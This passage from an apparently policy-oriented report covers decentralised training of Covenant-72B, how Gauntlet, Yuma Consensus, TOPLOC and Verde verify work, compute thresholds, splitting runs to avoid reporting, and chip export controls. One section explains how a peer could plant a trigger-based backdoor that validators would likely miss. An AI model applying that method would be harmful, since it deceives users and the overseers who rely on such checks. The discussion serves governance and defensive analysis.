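The quality of the finished model, Covenant-72B, is indirect evidence that Gauntlet kept out most of the useless work. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in conventional data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, from the open research project LLM360. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on the seven tests they used.

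| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

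Covenant-72B beats K2 on three tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, a respectable result for a model trained on less text than either. But the comparison is uncontrolled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in where they were trained. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on 14.2 billion tokens of better data, before which it scored 62.5, below both other models. The choice of data seems to have mattered at least as much here as the choice of network.

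The models used for comparison are also old. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and open models have improved a great deal since. IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, allows a rough comparison with newer models. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64.7, while *INTELLECT-2* reports 83.4 for QwQ-32B, a model less than half the size, and 82.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Both were already available in May 2025. The two teams may have run the test differently, and the newer models had special training in reasoning. Even so, Covenant-72B trails models over a year old by at least 18 points, which suggests that today's best open models are even further ahead.

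### How scores become payments

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. A subnet can have several validators, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the algorithm that combines their scores. Each validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens it and its supporters have committed.

1. Each validator submits a score for every peer it has evaluated.
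2. For each peer, the blockchain finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median.
3. It cuts any higher score down to that level.
4. It multiplies each score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. A peer's payment is proportional to its total.

Suppose validators with 80 percent of the stake give a peer a score of 0.1, while a dishonest group with the other 20 percent gives it 0.6. Without the third step the peer's total would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The median is 0.1, so the algorithm cuts the inflated score and the total falls to 0.10. If the dishonest group had 60 percent of the stake, the median would be 0.6 and the algorithm would cut nothing.

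Validators earn tokens too. A validator builds a bond with the peers it scores well and receives a share based on what those peers earn. Scoring a peer above the median can weaken the bond. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that peers and validators each receive 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens and the subnet's creator receives 18 percent.

The algorithm rewards agreement, which is not the same as accuracy, and it assumes that most of the stake is honest. Lui and Sun's analysis of 6.7 million records from all 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025, gives reason to doubt that assumption. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets (accounts) held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets would have been enough for a majority.

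Peers' rewards also correlated more strongly with stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with performance (0.1 to 0.3). But the performance score measured the validators' agreement, so it can't show how useful the work was. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets, so the figures don't show who held the stake on Subnet 3 during the Covenant run.

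### What remained central

Yuma Consensus spreads power over payments among validators, but it does not determine whose updates enter the model. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of selected uploads and the official copy of the weights for new peers. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and suggest that future versions could decentralise both tasks. In the account of Covenant-72B, a validator likewise chooses the uploads for everyone.

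Peers may alter their own software, but they have a strong financial reason to accept the validator's list. A peer that averages different uploads ends up with different weights, fails the synchronisation check and loses its income. The same risk makes peers follow decisions about training settings.

The Covenant team chose the data, which was mostly web text with a final mixture of instructions, synthetic text, code and mathematics. It also changed the training schedule during the run. Around the middle, it held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps because participation had been lower than expected and the run needed more time to reach its target amount of text. Later, when progress stalled, the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

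All the updates passed through Cloudflare's storage. Peers therefore did not have to connect to each other directly, and every upload had a reliable timestamp, but the network depended on one company. A government could probably interrupt such a run by ordering Cloudflare to close the accounts, without having to find any of the peers, although the project might move to another storage provider.

Finally, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot, so the developer alone decided how the official chat version would respond to users.

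### Two ways to check the computation itself

Gauntlet judges an update by its effect on the model, while other systems check whether a machine ran the computation it was supposed to run.

#### TOPLOC

In INTELLECT-2, outside machines wrote answers for the model to learn from, and a dishonest owner could have saved money by using a smaller model. Prime Intellect used a method called TOPLOC to detect this (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *TOPLOC*). After every 32 tokens, the outside machine picks the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes their positions and values in a 258-byte polynomial. A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the activations. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time.

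The match can't be exact, because different chips round numbers differently. TOPLOC uses large activations because they are less sensitive to rounding. The validator also allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. In tests on different chips and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 values. Runs with an altered prompt differed in at least 67, and runs with a different model in at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed cases in these tests.

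Smaller changes, such as light fine-tuning or a minor edit to the prompt, are harder to catch. TOPLOC also can't detect a worker that writes the answer with a small model and then runs the large one over it to produce the proof. *INTELLECT-2* added a check for this, which looks for too many tokens to which the large model assigns a low probability. Other checks stop workers from choosing easy problems or cutting their answers short. A worker whose file fails a check incurs a penalty and loses its place in the network.

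The workers also reported the rewards for their answers. *INTELLECT-2* describes only one check on these rewards, which is that they fall within fixed bounds, so a worker that ran the right model might still have reported a wrong answer as correct. The system removed the need to trust the workers, but it still required trust in Prime Intellect. The training cluster and the validators were trusted machines, and the servers that assigned tasks and distributed the weights were centralised.

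#### Verde

Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, compares the work of several providers (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). The client gives the same job to at least two of them and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first point at which their calculations diverged.

1. The providers send hashes (short digital fingerprints) of saved states of the training run. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the providers rerun that stretch and save more states, until only one training step remains in dispute.
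2. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation for which they had the same inputs but got different outputs.
3. The referee carries out that single operation and rejects whichever provider got it wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. If the providers save 20 states at each level, they have to repeat less than 6 percent of the job.

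This works only if honest providers get results that are identical to the last bit. Normally they don't, because chips add numbers in different orders and rounding makes (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). Gensyn therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order. It added about 60 percent to the computation needed to train and run a model with a billion weights on one type of chip. Having a second provider repeat the work at least doubles the computation again, but Arun and colleagues estimate that the total is less than ten times that of the original job. A cryptographic proof that needs no second provider takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job.

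Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them agree on a wrong result, there is no dispute to resolve. Verde is stricter than Gauntlet, because a provider that used extra data or better settings would fail its check. Gauntlet pays for such improvements, and they may have helped in the 1.2-billion-weight run, where the loss fell faster during the first half than in a conventional comparison run. Verde suits a client who can specify the whole job in advance, while Gauntlet suits a project that wants peers to compete.

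### Why valid work can still produce an unsafe model

The methods differ in whom they require people to trust, but none of them tests the model for dangerous behaviour.

| Method | What a pass shows | Who has to be honest | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | The update reduced the loss, and the peer probably used its assigned data | The validator | Bad behaviour that ordinary text doesn't reveal |
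| Yuma Consensus | Validators with enough stake supported the score | The holders of most of the stake | Any score that most of the stake supports |
| TOPLOC | The right model very probably processed the text | The validator | Slight changes to the model or prompt |
| Verde | The provider ran the specified program | At least one provider, and the referee | Flaws in the program or its data |

A peer in a Gauntlet run could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. It would train on its assigned data and mix in examples that teach the model the backdoor. The validator's random samples would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the LossScore might barely change, and Gauntlet has no specific test for backdoors. However, averaging with about 16 other updates would dilute the attack, and nobody has shown that it would have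 worked on Covenant-72B.

Verde would expose a provider that added a backdoor to a job if another provider did the same job honestly. But if the client's own data contained the backdoor, every honest provider would reproduce it, and Verde would not detect it. TOPLOC has a similar limit, since it can confirm that a certain model produced an answer but not that the model should have produced it.

A model can also become dangerous when no one cheats. It may learn harmful skills from ordinary training data, and an update that adds to them still counts as good work if it improves the model's predictions. The benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues report cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests, which would need a separate test. In a run like Covenant-72B, a test after training would come too late to keep the weights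 from the peers.

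## How large these training runs can get, and what that does to compute thresholds

Several laws and proposals regulate training runs by their size, because a developer can estimate it in advance, while a test of the finished model can come too late. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must take certain steps, such as notifying a regulator, or may not train at all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that they would rather limit training by the abilities of the finished model, but settle for compute because nobody can predict those abilities with confidence.

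### The main thresholds and the size of Covenant-72B

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, while developers of general-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

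Scher and colleagues go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the three other draft regimes that name a level for a ban set it higher, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷.

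To see where a decentralised run falls, multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, the model needs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weight takes about four more. Covenant-72B had 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

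| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Covenant-72B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | One twenty-first of the threshold |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents | About one 210th |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Just under half |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 48 times the threshold |

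The formula estimates the work that went into the model, which may be less than the work the peers did. In an average round, only about 17 of the 24 active peers contributed to the model. If the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only accepted updates, the whole network performed about 1.4 times as many operations as the formula estimates. A regulator would have to decide whether to count rejected work, although the decision makes no difference for Covenant-72B under either law.

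### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of the largest runs overall was growing about five-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, and considers it unlikely that decentralised developers will catch up this decade.

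Covenant-72B, which appeared three months later, suggests slower growth. It took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which was about 16 months older, so compute grew roughly five-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs don't establish a trend, but they hint that a shortage of chips is holding these networks back more than bandwidth is. Epoch AI calculated that heavier compression would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model eight times larger over the same connections. Because a larger model also needs more text, the compute could rise 64-fold. Covenant-72B was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but was trained on only about 10 percent more text, and its team had to lengthen the training schedule because too few peers took part.

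Decentralised runs are much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed and the frontier keeps moving. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a decentralised run would pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold about a year later if training compute grew 20-fold a year, and in early 2028 if it grew five-fold. It would pass California's 10²⁶ threshold around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2029 at the slower one. These dates are extrapolations from the two growth rates, and they hold only if networks can find the hardware.

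### How much hardware a network could gather

Networks start from a very small base, perhaps smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated the Covenant network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of what a frontier data centre could achieve. The settings in the Covenant paper imply a much lower speed. With about 17 contributing peers, each processing 11.8 million tokens in a 21-minute round, the network would run at 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a 4,000th of the data centre's speed. This lower figure also fits the length of the run better. At Epoch AI's speed, the run would have taken about six days, but Lidin and colleagues describe more than 3,600 rounds, which would take over seven weeks at 21 minutes each.

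To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI compared them with two existing projects that pool hardware on a large scale.

#### Folding@home

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that speed, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold and similar to the training runs behind GPT-4 and Llama 3.

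This calculation equates raw speed with training speed, which Kryś and colleagues warn against because training is a very different workload. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that even a frontier data centre achieves only 30 percent of its theoretical speed. At 30 percent, Folding@home would reach 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, below the EU threshold.

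The real figure would probably be lower still. Nearly all of the project's speed came from 280,000 graphics cards, which averaged about 8 trillion operations per second each, less than a hundredth of an H100's speed. Each card could work on its own piece of a simulation, whereas machines that train a model have to keep exchanging updates. Training many separate copies would also make the resulting model weaker than its FLOP count suggests. But home graphics cards are much faster now than at the project's peak in 2020, so the same number of volunteers could contribute more.

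#### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's network pays the owners of specialised machines for repeatedly performing a calculation called hashing. Epoch AI estimates that the machines and their sites are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre drawing about one gigawatt. A data centre of that size could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 30 times California's threshold.

Bitcoin's machines could not do this themselves, since their chips can do little except hashing. But the comparison shows that a network without a central owner can attract $30 billion of investment if the rewards are good enough. A training network would have to spend a similar sum on AI chips. The result also depends on whether the comparison uses investment or electricity. The efficiency figure from the mining company whose costs Epoch AI used implies that the Bitcoin network draws about 14 gigawatts in total,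 so matching its electricity use would mean building 14 such data centres.

A training network of that size would be hard to overlook. It would need so many advanced chips and so much power that its owners would probably put the chips in large facilities, as Bitcoin miners often do.

#### Idle chips in data centres

Epoch AI also counted the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s in the world, with less than 2 percent in the largest data centre. Many of these chips may be idle for long periods. If a network could use 1 percent of them for 100 days, at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed both legal thresholds. Folding@home's peak speed equals that of only about 2,500 H100s, so a decentralised run large enough to matter to regulators would be more likely to use spare capacity in data centres than home computers. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how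 much of that capacity a network could obtain.

Based on comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Growth would have to slow well before the networks caught up with the frontier. After five and a half years the frontier itself would be about 7,000 times larger, so a network that starts 1,000-fold behind would have to grow about seven-million-fold to reach it. Epoch AI's more generous estimate of the available hardware allows only a tiny fraction of that growth.

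### What DiLoCoX-107B showed

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the view that decentralised training runs are small. It describes pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over slow connections and calls it the largest model for training on decentralised clusters. The researchers work for a subsidiary of the telecommunications company China Mobile and the start-up Zero Gravity Labs.

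The paper reports a test of a training method on 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers. The team slowed the network with software that limited traffic to 1 gigabit per second. The paper doesn't identify who owned the servers, and nothing in it suggests that independent participants supplied them. "Decentralised" here refers to the slow links between clusters, so the experiment didn't test recruiting strangers or checking their work.

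The team also did not complete a usable model. It trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and reported the loss but no benchmark scores. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, it would need more than nine years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

The method did train 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over the same slow connection, partly because it compressed the updates and sent them while the chips continued training. Qi and colleagues call the drop in quality negligible, which seems too generous. After 4,000 steps, the model's loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training, or a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. Covenant-72B is a better guide to what many independent owners have achieved in training a model together from scratch.

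### Splitting a run below reporting limits

A compute threshold applies to the total compute used in a training run, wherever the chips are. But splitting the work between sites can leave each observer seeing only part of it, because a cloud provider sees only its own customers and an inspector sees only one site. Dividing or altering work to avoid regulation is called compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit into smaller ones that the bank doesn't have to report.

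The danger is greatest when a rule about models depends on a rule about hardware. A government might require developers to report large training runs, and find those who don't by registering large clusters. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would register clusters with more computing speed than 16 H100s and keep them in monitored facilities. A single cluster at that limit would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unregistered cluster isn't much of a threat. But modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that several clusters below proposed registration limits could together exceed existing compute thresholds.

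This is mainly a risk of distributed training, in which one developer controls all the sites and has a reason to keep quiet about them. An open network has to advertise for peers, and Covenant's also recorded scores and payments on a public blockchain, so regulators could have found it with a web search. The hard part would have been deciding whom to approach and how to reach peers in several countries. Better detection is the right response to a secret run, but it would do little to solve those problems.

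### How authorities could detect a split run

#### Registering memory as well as speed

Each participant in a DiLoCo or SparseLoCo run needs memory for the whole model and for other data that can take up more space than the weights. A limit on computing speed alone could miss a cluster of slower chips with a large memory. Scher and colleagues therefore count a cluster as large if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

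Their limit would have required every peer in the Covenant run to register. Each peer needed at least eight B200s, which together have 1,440 gigabytes of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s, according to Nvidia's specifications.

The definition of a cluster matters as much as the threshold. Scher and colleagues count chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Under the last criterion, machines on different continents that train one model form a single cluster, however slow their connections. The agreement also explicitly forbids splitting a cluster to avoid registration. Authorities would still have to discover that the machines were connected, but they wouldn't have to argue about whether the rule applied.

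In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it weren't, governments could lower the size at which clusters have to register, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies investigate. Each of these steps has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues set their registration threshold at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many, and they suggest that it might have to fall to eight. Lowering it would require more universities, small companies and hobbyists to register, and inspectors would have to visit more sites.

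#### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers could find out who is using them. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require providers to verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute. But a check at one provider can't reveal a run spread over several. Kryś and colleagues expect such runs to be hard to detect unless providers share information, and they consider work on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow.

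Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They propose a way to detect split workloads using what providers can realistically observe, and conclude that it works efficiently against a range of possible evaders. The method depends on providers' cooperation, so it doesn't cover developers who own their chips or rent from a company in a country without compute rules. For rented chips, the most useful change would be to apply the rules to a customer's combined use across accounts and providers. A limit for each account or building is easier to administer, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total.

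#### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a secret run know things that satellites and power meters can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check that countries keep an agreement. Three of them are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to chips, and need considerable research before anyone can rely on them. Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, and they can reward informants as well as protect them from retaliation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for both protection and incentives.

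It is hard to say how well this would work, because according to Baker and colleagues it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A run spread over many sites is likely to need more technicians, suppliers and landlords than a run at one site, so splitting a run may make it easier for someone to report it. But if a small, committed group controls all the sites, a reward may not persuade any of them to report it. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months. They count large, decentralised collections of chips among the things governments would need to rule out, but their confidence doesn't necessarily apply to smaller runs.

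#### Inspections and sales records

Scher and colleagues' draft would give governments 120 days to list their large clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors could visit declared sites and, with the approval of the United States and China, carry out "challenge inspections" where they suspected a violation. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

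Inspectors first need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be easy to find and think intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For the smaller sites, authorities would have to rely more on chip distributors' sales records and buyers' financial records than on satellite images. Rahman likewise recommends forensic accounting and chip tracking, alongside whistleblowing and limits on memory and speed.

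Sales records are especially useful against a split run because one developer may have bought the chips for every site. An investigator who traces the purchases to that developer doesn't have to infer the connection from network traffic. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no such records, and chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because they expect few such chips to remain outside the registered clusters. Registries and location checks for individual chips would be stricter than monitoring sales.

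Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it, and they recommend confining it to large-scale compute. But a split training run consists of small sites, so the harder a government tries to find one, the harder it is to keep to that limit.

### Whether thresholds are failing

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought in autumn 2024 that compute thresholds were already becoming obsolete. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that as compute gets cheaper, any fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, they miss the increasingly capable models that developers can train with less compute. By Ball's account, models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after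 its release. OpenAI's o1 models added another problem because they gave better answers by using more compute when run, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Ball's latest reason for doubt was decentralised training. He argued that if customer checks began at a published threshold, people would know how far to divide their work to avoid them. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can span different owners, at least at a modest scale, and Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo to combine two generations of its own chips.

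However, there is good evidence that the largest runs will stay visible. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent and apply it to far more chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect leading companies to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. These companies also have little reason to hide a run from regulators by making it slower and more expensive.

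Ball's objection to a fixed number is stronger than his objection about splitting. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year, by a factor of three according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, it takes less than three years for a run of Covenant-72B's size to produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would cut that to about nine months. These gains come even if every developer trains in a single building and reports the run honestly. Scher and colleagues accept the point, which is why their agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

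Decentralised projects can also start from an existing model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. A network that does this benefits from all the compute used to train the published weights while adding little of its own. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate their agreement, because nobody can recall the weights already in circulation. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

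How much this matters depends on what a threshold is for. California's law is meant to make the leading companies disclose how they handle serious risks. Those companies are easy to identify, and a volunteer network that passes 10²⁶ FLOP some years after them does little to undermine that aim. Ball himself considered thresholds reasonable for getting the largest developers to talk to the government. But a single undetected run could defeat a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Such a ban would require governments to find small clusters, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

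## What control over advanced chips can and cannot restrict

Hardware gating means restricting what people can train or run by limiting who gets advanced chips or what the chips can do. Governments already restrict who gets them through export controls. Chips that enforce rules themselves, for example by slowing down when a permit expires, are mostly still designs. Either method can leave a project short of compute, but neither gives anyone a say in how the project is run or removes copies of the model that people already have.

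### From the factory to the rented server

Few parties handle an accelerator before its first sale, but many may handle it afterwards, so a government has its best chance of controlling it early.

#### Fabrication and memory

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023. These chips include AI accelerators. With so few plants, a government can ask each one to check its customers.

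A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a factory abroad. The United States began to address this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. It requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the designer has a recognised status or they can show otherwise. A further rule in November 2026 left them fewer ways to show otherwise. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel, among other countries, can no longer qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status.

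An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how the United States extended its export controls to this memory. The control matters even for accelerators that American companies never handle, because a country that makes its own processors may still have to import the memory.

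#### The export licence

Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best accelerators to China. The ban covers the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and the newer Rubin generation. License applications to export the older H200 faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review.

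The new policy capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers, required an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on H200s that entered the country on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

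Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants technology companies to use domestic processors. Beijing's import policy was holding up those chips, which the American government had already cleared for export.

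#### Resale

A buyer with lawful papers can still resell the chip or move it. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

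The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where a sale needs a licence, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the required reports are made.

#### Cloud rental

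Anyone who can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. For years the bureau's guidance treated this as outside export law, because a cloud provider ships nothing to the customer. Under the November rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a certain amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

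The limit is 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

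At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about 25 days to match the compute behind Covenant-72B and about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. So the rule still allows modest models to be trained and is aimed at large ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The limit also applies when an operator takes on such a customer long after buying the chips. Operators that already served these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

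Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers an intermediary that trains models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, so it is risky for the supplier not to ask.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. A court might ask why the bureau no longer thinks it needs those powers.

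### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so officials can check whether someone has diverted them. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

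*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which allows the required mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site as enough. The department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a periodic audit, and says inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. The objection seems right, since the bill is meant to catch owners who have something to hide.

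By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They had also approved two other measures for the package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, which could settle the doubts about the November rule. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

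The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is further behind. The Senate passed it and sent it to the House, but it isn't one of the three measures Eastland names. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information and require an investigation of any credible report within 60 days. It would not require any change to the chips.

### Four mechanisms for controlling chips after sale

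Export law depends on knowing where chips are after they are sold, and sometimes on being able to disable them. Ansari rates how ready the technology for this is, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are based on research published up to early 2026, and chip makers have since made further progress on location checks.

#### An ownership registry

A registry would work much like a land register.

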